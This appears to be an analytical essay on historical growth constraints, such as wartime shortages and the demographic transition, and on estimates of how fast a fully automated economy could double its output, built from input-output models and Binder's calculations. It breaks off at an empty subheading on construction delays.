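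The shortage of metals was mostly over by mid-1943. Many historians credit the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminium, but *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) argues that it came too late. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, monthly munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak. In the plan's first quarter of full operation, the government agencies that received carbon steel passed on only 93% of their allotments to contractors, which suggests that steel was no longer very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the earlier delays came mainly from the time it takes to build and equip factories. If so, better planning could not have removed them.

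German submarines created another shortage by attacking the tankers that carried oil from Texas and Louisiana to the East Coast. Refineries in the Northeast ran short even though the country had plenty of oil. Shipyards could build replacement tankers, but they needed steel, which was scarce in 1942. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that by 1944, engines and skilled workers limited the yards more than steel did.

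Rubber was harder to replace. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off 97% of the American supply (Field 2023, *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*). The stockpile peaked that April at 634,000 long tons, less than the country had used in 1941. The government paid for 51 plants to make synthetic rubber, but the first to produce its main ingredient, butadiene, did not open until April 1943. When synthetic rubber became plentiful in 1944, manufacturers lacked the milling capacity to process it. Later that year they ran short of workers, and in early 1945 they ran short of carbon black, which strengthens rubber. Most products also needed some natural rubber, and stocks of it had fallen to 94,000 tons by the end of 1944.

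Manpower became the main problem towards the end of 1943. The armed forces grew from 330,000 people in 1939 to more than 12 million in 1945, and unemployment fell to 1.5%. The War Production Board called manpower the only really tight resource of 1944. Even then, it described local shortages in particular skills and plants more than a general lack of workers.

#### What happened to productivity

Output soared, but Field (2023) finds in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that manufacturers became less efficient. He estimates that manufacturing TFP fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, which would leave it almost a fifth lower, after rising by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941. He thinks the main cause was the sudden switch to unfamiliar products. American factories used machines designed for a single job, so a plant that changed from cars to bombers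 had to stop, scrap much of its equipment and start learning again. Shortages then interrupted production, and firms made them worse by hoarding supplies, as the Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* describes.

This can be true despite the well-known wartime gains in efficiency, because a bomber plant may improve every month and still be less efficient than the car plant it replaced. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that labour productivity in munitions rose rapidly until the autumn of 1943. But Simon Kuznets, who measured national output during the war, judged that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75% as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939.

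The size of the fall in productivity is uncertain because no market set the prices of weapons. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, the higher price reflected extra output, but if it was worth only two, much of the increase was inflation and productivity was lower. The economist Robert Gordon still doubts that productivity fell. Field has more trust in his comparison of 1941 with 1948, years when most production was for civilians, and he still finds a fall of 1.4% a year.

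A fully automated economy that reinvested everything would similarly have to convert consumer-goods factories to making machinery, power equipment and robots, so its productivity might fall before its output grew rapidly. Flexible robots could make the conversion easier than it was in 1942.

The wartime record doesn't show how much faster the economy could have grown. Munitions output levelled off in late 1943 and early 1944 largely because the military was cutting its orders. Labour was scarce by then, but the government also had most of the weapons it wanted.

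### When more output stopped producing more people

Over centuries, the most important constraint may have been the number of people. While higher output still led to a larger population, growth could speed up. With twice as many people and twice as much capital, an economy with enough land could produce about twice as much using the same methods. The larger population also discovered better methods, so output more than doubled and the next doubling came sooner.

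The fall in birth rates from about 1880, part of the demographic transition, broke this link. Davidson argues that capital and technology alone could not keep growth accelerating, partly because new ideas became harder to find. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, but output per person has grown at a constant rate.

Suppose that doubling the level of technology requires eight times as much research. The number of researchers must then grow by 6% a year for technology to improve by 2% a year. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, technology would improve by a third of 1% a year. Davidson therefore considers stagnation a plausible future if population growth keeps slowing and machines do not take over research.

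The timing supports this explanation only in part. World population growth kept speeding up until the 1960s, because death rates fell in poorer countries. Many of these additional people had little schooling and few chances to do research, which may be why they did not speed up growth at the frontier. France's birth rate began to fall about a century before those of its neighbours, yet its economy kept growing. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because France could use ideas from abroad and the theory is about the world's stock of ideas.

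### Which constraints would automated labour remove?

In each case, relieving one shortage let output grow until another input ran short. The order in which inputs ran short depended on what the economy started with. The United States in 1940 had idle workers and too few machine tools, so labour became scarce last. Japan in 1990 had plenty of capital but a workforce that was about to shrink.

We can infer little from the order of constraints about how tight the next one will be. American metal shortages eased within about two years because the country could build more mills and smelters, but the shortage of natural rubber lasted throughout the war because nobody could make more of it in time. Human labour has limited growth for so long that we have not yet seen what would limit it next.

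The researcher Carl Shulman expects that limit to be loose. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argues that growth would no longer depend on the number of people, but on how quickly machines could copy every part of the economy. He also notes that the world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as it did when people calculated by hand, but output has not grown to match because other inputs did not keep up. Historically, each doubling of computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling.

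The table applies this distinction to the historical constraints. Automated labour would remove the constraints caused by a lack of people, but it would do less about materials, construction time and bad planning.

| Constraint | Evidence that it bound | Effect of automated labour |
|---|---|---|
| End of surplus farm labour, East Asia | Wages rose and investment brought less growth, though fast growth continued for years | Remove |
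| Falling returns to capital, East Asia | Japan's capital-output ratio rose from 1.9 to 2.4 in the 1990s as returns fell | Loosen: robots can operate new machines, but land and ores stay limited |
| Fewer methods left to copy, East Asia | Slowdowns typically came near 60% of the leader's income | Loosen: machines could do research, and copying factories needs no new methods |
| Ageing workforce, Japan and China | Working-age populations peaked in the mid-1990s and early 2010s | Remove |
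| Soviet slowdown | Capital grew more than twice as fast as output in the 1970s | Remove the labour shortage; leave the planning errors |
| Oil, 1973–74 | Japan's output fell, but South Korea's kept growing | Leave at first; loosen as new equipment replaces old |
| Factories and machine tools, 1940–41 | The government rationed machine tools before almost anything else | Loosen: more workers can build them, but construction still takes time |
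| Metals, 1942–43 | A lack of steel and components forced cuts in shipbuilding in July 1942 | Loosen: mills can expand if they have ore and power |
| Shipping, 1942–43 | Northeastern refineries ran short of oil | Loosen: shipyards could replace losses faster |
| Natural rubber, 1942–45 | US consumption halved in 1942 | Leave: trees take years to grow, and the substitute was imperfect |
| Wartime manpower, 1943–45 | Unemployment fell to 1.5%, and skilled workers were scarce | Remove |
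| Demographic transition | Growth at the frontier stopped accelerating after birth rates fell | Remove, if machines can also do research |

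## How fast could a fully automated economy copy itself?

The method for calculating how quickly an economy's machines, buildings and power plants could copy themselves comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first published in German in the 1930s. He described an economy in which industries make everything from one another's products. Workers consume only what they need to keep working, and everything else goes back into production. He also assumed that the supply of workers could grow without limit. This assumption described real economies poorly, but it would be accurate under full automation.

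### A two-industry economy

Consider an economy that makes only machines and energy. Its machines never wear out, nobody consumes anything, and each industry has a fixed recipe.

| Product | Machines used up per unit | Energy used up per unit | Machines needed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Energy | 0 | 0.1 | 3 |

The first two columns of numbers show the parts and power that go into each unit of output. The last column shows the equipment an industry must own to make one unit a year, which it still has at the end of the year.

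Let m be the yearly output of machines and e the yearly output of energy. Energy output has to cover what both industries use:

e = 0.2m + 0.1e, so e = 0.22m

After supplying its own parts, the machine industry has 0.8m left with which to expand the economy. The two industries together own m + 3e machines, which comes to 1.67m. If both grow at a rate g, this stock must grow by g × 1.67m a year, so

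g = 0.8m / 1.67m = 0.48 per year

and the economy doubles every 0.693/0.48 = 1.44 years.

With 100 machines, for example, the economy would put 60 in machine factories and 40 in power plants. The factories would make 60 machines a year and use 12 of them as parts, which leaves 48 to add to the economy. No other split would add more. With 70 machines in the factories and 30 in the power plants, the factories would run short of energy, and the economy would add only 36 machines a year. With 50 in each, it would have more energy than it could use and would add only 40.

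Now suppose engineers halve the machinery a power plant needs, from 3 units to 1.5. The total stock falls to 1.33m, and growth rises to 0.8/1.33 = 0.60 per year, a doubling every 1.16 years. The gain is large because the power plants held 40% of all the machines. Halving the machinery that the machine factories need instead would raise growth further, to 0.69. In general, reducing the machinery needed for one kind of capital speeds up growth substantially only if that kind makes up a large part of the total.

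Wear is easy to add. If 6% of the machines wear out each year, growth in the original example falls from 0.48 to 0.42.

The growth rate in this model is also the rate of return on capital. If a unit of energy costs 1.6 times as much as a machine, both industries earn 48% a year on the equipment they own. At any other price, one industry would be more profitable and investors would avoid the other.

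### From two industries to 398

A real economy has hundreds of industries, so the equations need matrices, which are tables of numbers that one can multiply together. Let the matrix A hold what each industry uses up per unit of output, K the capital it needs in place, and D the capital it must replace each year. Let x be the list of every industry's output. If the economy reinvests everything and grows at a rate g, then

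x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Output on the left equals the materials used up, plus replacements for worn-out capital, plus new capital. Rearranging gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹K x = (1/g) x

where I is the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying the list of outputs by the matrix on the left returns the same list, scaled up or down by a single number. Mathematicians call such a list an eigenvector and the number an eigenvalue. For the economy of machines and energy, the largest eigenvalue is 2.08, which is 1/0.48. It is the number of years that the economy's surplus would take to match its whole stock of capital if none of the surplus went into new production along the way.

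A large matrix has many eigenvalues, but only the largest gives a growth path on which every industry needed for production has positive output. Economists call the growth rate on that path the maximum self-reproduction rate, or the von Neumann growth rate. Industries that supply only consumers produce nothing on this path, because making consumer goods such as toys would slow growth.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to the United States. Binder takes the recipes from the 2017 input-output tables of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. He also uses the agency's estimates of the equipment and structures each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4%. He adds highways, water systems and publicly owned power plants because private industry depends on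 them, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

The first estimate assumes that labour costs nothing. It then depends mainly on how many hours plants run, because a factory running three shifts makes more from the same equipment than one running a single shift.

| How plants run | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
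| At full capacity within their present shifts | 0.77 | 0.90 years |
| Around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance ("emergency" capacity) | 0.85 | 0.82 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 0.50 years |

The middle two cases rely on a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce at full capacity and in an emergency. Nobody has tested those answers across the whole economy, and in the Second World War many factories lost efficiency when they switched to urgent new work. The last case is a theoretical limit, since tools wear out and hot equipment has to cool. Its growth rate is so high partly because many businesses now leave their equipment idle most of the week. In Binder's data, construction operates for only 40 of the week's 168 hours.

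Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall somewhere between the last two cases. He assumes a machine wears out at the same annual rate however hard it works. If wear instead rose in line with output, growth would be only slightly lower, by about 0.025 at emergency capacity and 0.09 at the theoretical limit.

### What machine workers would cost

Labour would still cost something, because somebody would have to build the robots and the computers that control them. Binder assumes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works almost without a break. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so he counts one robot as a replacement for about four people. At $30 an hour, the robot's work is worth about $260,000 a year, and it pays for itself in six weeks.

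The humanoid price is a forecast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, built in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. But their parts resemble those of a car, and car factories make cars for far less. Binder notes that Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

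For computing, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second would plausibly match the human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many and runs all year, so it could replace about 130 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. With its share of the building, cooling and power supply, it costs about $425,000, or $3,300 per worker replaced. Binder gives a payback time of about a week. At the $70,000 a year he assumes for a worker, it would be closer to two and a half weeks, but the difference hardly matters for growth.

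A worker's share of a robot and a server comes to about $10,000 in total. Each American worker now uses $424,000 of other capital, by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, so paying for machine workers barely slows the economy. At emergency capacity, growth falls from 0.85 to 0.79 per year.

Binder then repeats the calculation with a robot that costs ten times as much and with ten times as much computing per worker. Growth falls to 0.46 at emergency capacity. With plants running as they do now, it falls from 0.56 to 0.33, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1.

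Binder writes that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. This seems inconsistent with his own results, in which the increase removes about 40% of the growth. A robot cost of $300,000 is also plausible, since it is close to his figure for present prices. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of ten thousand. If the true figure were a hundred times his central estimate, replacing one worker would take about $330,000 worth of data centre, and computing would become one of the economy's largest kinds of capital. The claim that machine labour is nearly free therefore depends on AI systems being about as efficient as the central estimate implies, or reaching that efficiency soon afterwards.

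An economy growing at its maximum rate would also produce a very different mix of goods from today's. At the central costs, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to nearly 20% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. These shares use today's prices, which would change. The present economy would need several years to shift towards this mix.

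### From free labour to partial saving

Binder makes two further deductions to bring the calculation closer to a real economy. He doubles the capital needed for mining and for oil and gas extraction, to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. He also assumes that new equipment takes a month to become useful and new buildings take six months. The last row of the table adds consumption by people.

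| Assumptions, each added to those above | Plants run as now | Full capacity | Emergency capacity | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

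The rate of 0.59 in the fourth row gives the doubling time of 1.2 years. The economy would double in about nine months if plants never stopped, and in a year and a half if they ran as they do now. The estimate therefore assumes round-the-clock production as well as full automation, which is reasonable because machines can run overnight.

All of these figures assume today's production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that switching to better-suited methods, without any new inventions, could raise the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 per year.

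Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. He set aside Ireland, where multinational companies report profits from production elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures looked wrong. The other 16 countries had maximum growth rates between 0.39 (Germany) and 0.68 (France), with a mean of 0.54. Their doubling times ranged from 1 to 1.8 years.

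These tables divide each economy into only 45 industries. For the United States they give 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables. Binder attributes the gap to averaging, because a broad category mixes products that help the economy reproduce with others that don't. A version with 71 US industries, also in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives 0.57, so the amount of detail changes the result only slightly. The check shows that the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry. It is weaker evidence about the method, since Binder applied much the same method to every country. The list also leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

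### How much would people reinvest?

Nobody expects people to give up all consumption so that factories can multiply. To estimate how much they would consume, Binder uses a standard model named after the economist Frank Ramsey, in which a planner divides output between consumption now and growth later. It gives

growth = (maximum rate − discount rate) / elasticity of marginal utility

The discount rate measures how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar at an elasticity of 1 and cuts it to a quarter at an elasticity of 2.

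The formula follows from comparing the gain from waiting with its cost. Output that people reinvest grows at the maximum rate. The value of an extra dollar of consumption meanwhile falls at the discount rate, because it comes later, and also at the elasticity times the growth rate, because people are richer by then. If the return is higher than these two losses combined, people do better to consume less now. If it is lower, they do better to consume more. At the best split, the two sides are equal:

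maximum rate = discount rate + elasticity × growth

The last row of Binder's table fits a discount rate of about 0.10 and an elasticity of 1.5. At emergency capacity, for example, (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5 is about 0.33, close to the 0.32 in the table. People would then reinvest about 55% of what the economy produces after replacing worn-out capital. On the same measure, China reinvested about a third during its boom.

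Other choices give quite different results. The next table shows doubling times for an economy with a maximum rate of 0.59.

| Discount rate | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 1.5 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2 years | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.10 | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.20 | 1.8 years | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |

Estimates of the elasticity range from about 1 to 2, according to Binder. He cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. But the evidence comes from people whose incomes grow by a few per cent a year, and we don't know whether they would make the same trade-off if waiting two years could double what they had. A discount rate of 0.10 is high by economists' standards. Binder considers such rates because explosive growth might bring political instability or catastrophe, and people who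 doubt they will live to enjoy the returns have less reason to wait for them.

A single planner is also an odd way to model an economy of competing owners. When machines do all the work, all income goes to the owners of capital, so growth depends on what they do with it. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* shows that if owners consume part of their profits, growth equals the return on capital multiplied by the share of profits they save. At a return of 0.59 a year with half of profits saved, growth would be about 0.30 and output would double every 2.3 years. Binder gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That requires a maximum growth rate of at least 0.83 a year, which means running plants for even more hours than at emergency capacity.

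Binder expects competition to push saving up. Suppose two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the second's output after two years. This is a good argument about military rivals, but it is less convincing about individual owners, many of whom might be content to grow rich more slowly than their neighbours.

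Growth could fall below the explosive threshold of 30% a year if several assumptions each proved moderately too optimistic. With robots and computing at ten times the central cost, growth at emergency capacity would be 0.46 a year. Costlier mining and construction delays would lower it to roughly 0.36, and the saving rule behind Binder's last row would lower it further to about 0.17. Output would then double about every four years, which is still faster than any large economy has grown in peacetime.

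### Why wouldn't it grow like China?

An economy built from factories like China's could grow several times as fast as China did during its boom if it reinvested all its output. Its growth rate would be s/v − δ, where s is the share of output reinvested, v is the ratio of capital to annual output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With s at 42%, v at 3 and δ at 5%, growth is 0.42/3 − 0.05 = 0.09, or 9% a year, close to what China achieved. If China had reinvested everything, growth would have been 1/3 − 0.05 = 0.28, or 28% a year.

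The next step is to leave out housing. In the United States, homes make up about a third of all buildings and equipment, and the shelter they provide counts as about a tenth of output. If the same shares applied to China, removing housing would reduce the capital-output ratio from 3 to about 2.2. Homes wear out slowly, so removing them would also raise the average rate of wear to about 7%. Growth would then be 0.45 − 0.07 = 0.38.

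| Economy | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| China's boom, with 42% of output reinvested | 0.09 | 7.7 years |
| The same economy with all output reinvested | 0.28 | 2.4 years |
| The same, without housing | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| US production methods and the fastest-growing mix of industries, including robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| The same, at emergency capacity | 0.79 | 0.88 years |

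The last two rows are Binder's. Part of the increase from 0.38 to 0.56 comes from American industry needing less capital (the $34 trillion he counts was about 1.7 times US output in 2017). The rest comes from excluding industries, such as shops and hospitals, that use a lot of capital without helping the economy reproduce. Mining and construction delays then lower 0.79 to 0.59.

Reinvesting everything accounts for the largest step, tripling growth without any change in how factories work. The comparison with China therefore shows how much consumption people would have to postpone more than it casts doubt on Binder's engineering. China did not have enough workers to reinvest everything.

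### Other estimates

Published doubling times that assume full automation vary more than Binder suggests when he says his one-year figure is in line with other calculations. They vary mainly because they rest on different assumptions about consumption and new technology.

Hanson's 18-month doubling time comes from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In that model, computers keep getting cheaper as they take over human jobs, so part of the growth comes from continuing technical progress. Binder gets a similar doubling time with no technical progress.

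Trammell and Korinek focus more on what would make growth fast than on how fast it would be. They find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. The new growth rate would depend on how many machines a machine can build in a year, which Binder tries to measure.

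Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) arrive at a much lower figure in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. A fully automated economy in their model eventually grows by about 18% a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). That is a continuous rate of 0.17, or a doubling every 4.2 years. Their model has a single kind of output, which people can consume or invest, so the economy cannot speed up by specialising in machinery. For illustration, a capital-output ratio of 2.5 and 6% wear give a maximum rate of 0.34, and the saving formula then gives 0.17 with a discount rate of 0.04 and an elasticity of 1.8. These values are not Korinek and Suh's own.

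Coefficient Giving, the foundation where Binder works, uses the 18% figure as its central assumption but acknowledges that it may be too low. The essay cites a more recent paper in which growth has no upper limit once machines both build the next generation of machines and automate research.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that with existing physical technology and fully automated thinking, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. They expect growth to then speed up as production methods improve. Shulman also expects initial doubling times of about a year or less. He argues that physics allows much faster copying, since some living things reproduce within days or weeks. His shortest doubling times therefore assume technology that does not yet exist.

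| Estimate | Doubling time | Assumption behind the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2001 | 18 months | Computers keep getting cheaper |
| Trammell and Korinek | No single figure | Depends on how many machines a machine can build |
| Korinek and Suh | 4.2 years | People consume much of a single kind of output |
| Davidson and Hadshar | About 1 year at first | Industry reinvests its output, and methods improve later |
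| Shulman | A year or less at first | Technology eventually approaches the speed of living things |
| Binder, all output reinvested | 1.2 years | Existing methods, an economy specialised for growth |
| Binder, with consumption | 2.2 years | As above, but people consume nearly half |

The GATE model from Epoch AI, a research institute, links investment in chips to automation and then to growth. In its default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast notes *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*. This is a figure for one year, not a steady growth rate. It depends on how soon AI automates most tasks, and the scenario's date for this looks far too early.

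The agreement around one year is weaker evidence than it appears because the studies are not fully independent. Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his work, and the estimates near one year all assume that almost all industrial output goes into more industry. Allowing for consumption removes most of the difference from Korinek and Suh. Binder's figure with consumption is 2.2 years, and less favourable costs could raise it to about four.

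### How far can we trust the calculation?

The tables measure goods in dollars rather than physical units such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. If every buyer pays the same price for steel, this choice doesn't affect the growth rate, because the price cancels out of the equations. Using dollars causes errors only when buyers pay different prices for the same product or when one category covers very different products. For example, a dollar spent on semiconductors could buy a simple sensor or part of an advanced AI chip, and the factories that make the two have little in common.

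Forecasts that assume fixed recipes have sometimes been accurate. Binder reports that Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy did not change radically between 1945 and 1950, whereas in Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is today.

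The capital figures are less detailed than the recipes. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes them for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder assumes that all the smaller industries within each one use the same amount of capital per dollar of output. A maker of machine tools and a maker of farm machinery may need quite different amounts. These errors could make the result too high or too low, and they affect heavy industry, which matters most to the result. Binder wrote the technical appendices with a lot of help from an AI system, Claude, and calls them less polished than the rest.

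Binder counts equipment and structures but not land, an omission that matters little for the first few doublings if factories can use cheap sites. He also leaves out software, designs and other intangible capital, which are worth roughly a tenth as much as the capital he includes, according to the official accounts. If the economy had to reproduce all of this intangible capital, growth would fall by about a tenth. But a second factory can use the same blueprints as the first, so the true effect should be smaller. The omission of raw materials and half-finished goods is a stronger objection, because a larger economy needs larger stocks of them, though Binder's allowance for delivery delays covers part of this.

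The calculation also treats the United States as if it did not trade. This is correct for the world as a whole, but American companies buy many of their chips and electronic parts from Asia. The calculation assumes that making those parts takes the same capital as making electronics in American factories. Advanced chip factories are among the most expensive buildings in the world, so this assumption probably overstates growth somewhat. The effect should be modest unless computing needs are much larger than Binder assumes.

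Finally, one robot can replace four workers only if it keeps up with a person and has work to do at night. If plants run as they do now, many will close in the evening, so a robot might replace only one or two people. At worst, this would be like paying $120,000 for a robot that replaces four workers. That price is well within the tenfold test, so overestimating how many workers a robot replaces could lengthen the doubling time by a few months but would not rule out rapid growth.

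## How long would the first doubling take?

Even with every job automated, the US economy could not start growing at its maximum rate, because it has too few of the factories that make machines, metals and other factories. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. After that, growth would approach the maximum rate, with a doubling every year or so.

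### The wrong mix of industries

Six industries, led by construction and machinery, would supply about 62% of output in an economy growing at its maximum rate. They supply only about 10% of American output now, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Much of the rest is consumer goods and services, such as restaurant meals and insurance, which can't be used to build steel mills.

In the two-industry economy of machines and energy, a bad starting mix delays growth. The economy grows fastest, at 48% a year, with 60 of every 100 machines in machine factories and 40 in power plants. Suppose it starts with only 20 machines in the factories and 80 in the power plants. The factories make 20 machines a year and use 4 of them as parts, so the stock of machines at first grows by only 16% a year.

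Power is already plentiful, so every new machine should go to the factories, which then grow at 0.8 per year. After 2.2 years the factories have 120 machines and the power plants still have 80. The economy has doubled in size and reached the best mix, and its next doubling takes only 1.4 years.

Binder expects that, with machinery scarce, investors in a real economy would outbid everyone else for machines and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. Idle factories would restart, and for a while factories might employ more people than they do now.

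### Modelling the transition

Binder models the change with input-output tables that divide the US economy into 71 industries, because more detailed tables would make the computation too slow. A planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to put new capital. No industry can make more than its capital allows, and the economy cannot use more of any product than it makes. Consumption and net exports stay at today's level.

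The doubling time then depends on which product is measured. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes so little of them. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, since they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Every industry needs power, so the doubling time for utilities is a conservative estimate for the whole economy.

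| Assumptions | Utilities double after | Quadruple after | Reach eight times after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at central cost, plants run as now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same, plants run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These times assume that new equipment starts working immediately. Paying for robots and computing makes little difference, but running plants around the clock nearly halves the time to the first doubling, because existing factories can raise output before anyone builds new ones. This gain is also the hardest to get early on, because night shifts need workers and there are still few robots. People who had lost office jobs to AI could fill some of the shifts, but they would need training.

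Doubling electricity supply in four or five years has a precedent. China nearly doubled its generation between 2002 and 2007 with human labor. American generation took about ten years to double in the 1950s and 1960s. China would also start a transition to an automated economy today from a better position than the United States, since it makes more than half of the world's steel and about 30% of the world's manufactured goods.

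#### Saving and scrapping

If consumption stays fixed while output grows, the economy must invest a growing share of its output. In the model, that share passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. But the first doubling can happen with much less investment. If plants run around the clock, limiting investment to 50% of output lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to 2.6. With a limit of 30% it takes 3.8 years, and with 20%, close to the present American share, it takes a little under six.

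Investing more than about 70% of output does not shorten the first doubling any further. When people give up haircuts, they free some labour and shop space, but these do not become machine tools, and there is a limit to how fast machine-tool makers can expand. Saving matters more later, when the economy has enough industry to use it.

Scrapping old buildings and equipment to reuse their materials hardly helps either. It brings the first doubling forward by at most a few months, even if builders recover an unrealistically large share of the materials. Most existing capital is being used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

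Postponing purchases of durable goods, such as cars and refrigerators, has a negligible effect in the model, where they make up less than 2% of consumption. In the official accounts, they make up about a tenth of American consumer spending. Imports and retail margins probably explain part of the gap, but the model may underestimate how much a country could gain by converting its car plants to other production, as the United States did in 1942.

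#### How much does the size of the initial investment matter?

A simpler calculation treats the automated industries as a separate sector that reinvests everything and grows at a rate r. The old economy stays the same size and adds a share s of its output Y to the new sector each year. After t years the new sector's capital is

K = (sY / r) × (e^(rt) − 1)

It matches the old economy's capital, vY, when

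t = ln(1 + rv/s) / r

The first doubling takes 4.3 years if r is 0.59, the capital-output ratio v is 2.5 and s is 13%, roughly the share of output that Americans now put into buildings, equipment and housing. Halving the investment to 6.5% adds 1.1 years. Even with a thousandth of output, it would take only about 12 years. The new sector soon produces most of its own investment, so starting with half as much delays the first doubling by at most the time the sector takes to double.

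### The turnpike theorem

The planner's goal makes little difference to these results. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 20 years should spend most of that time doing almost the same things as one who wants as much electricity as possible.

The economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow explained why in 1958. They compared the problem to a long drive on which the quickest route uses a motorway (or turnpike), even if neither end of the journey is near it. In an economy, the motorway is the fastest-growing mix of industries. The planner should move the economy to that mix, let it grow, then switch to shoe factories near the end. The detour isn't worthwhile on a short journey, so a planner who wants more shoes next year should build shoe factories now.

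The theorem assumes that someone plans far ahead. In a market, high prices for scarce machine tools would encourage investors to make more of them, which would push the economy in the same direction as such a planner would. But investors don't know future demand, and some would wait to see whether the boom lasted. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder, and a comment introducing a forum copy of it makes the related criticism that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

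Slow reactions by investors would make the first doubling take longer than in the model. But companies may have spent years building robots, data centres and power plants before full automation arrives. The economy would then start closer to the fastest-growing mix than it was in 2017, the year the tables cover.

### How delays slow growth

Factories and power plants take time to build, and the materials that go into them produce nothing while they wait. Suppose capital K produces output at a rate a, owners reinvest all of it, and this output takes T years to become working capital. The capital that starts work today then comes from output produced T years ago:

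new capital per year at time t = a × K(t − T)

If capital grows steadily at a rate g, the stock was smaller T years ago by a factor of e^(−gT). Dividing both sides by today's capital gives

g = a × e^(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides, so one has to find it by trial. For a = 0.8 and a half-year delay, try g = 0.59. Then e^(−0.295) is 0.74, and 0.8 × 0.74 is 0.59, so the guess is right. (Binder's main estimate is also 0.59, but only by coincidence.)

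| Delay | Growth if a = 0.1 | Growth if a = 0.8 | Growth if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Half a year | 0.095 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| One year | 0.091 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Two years | 0.084 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

A two-year delay removes about a sixth of the growth in the slow economy, half in the middle one and 70% in the fast one. Faster-growing economies lose more because they have much more capital under construction relative to what they have finished. With a two-year delay, about 6% of the capital that owners have paid for is unfinished at 3% growth, compared with more than half at a growth rate of 0.38.

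Better machinery also helps less when delays are long. Raising a from 0.8 to 2 multiplies growth by 2.5 with no delay, but only by 1.6 with a two-year delay. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought) gives a similar delay as one reason to expect that robots building robots will speed up growth more slowly than AI improving AI.

#### What delays does Binder assume?

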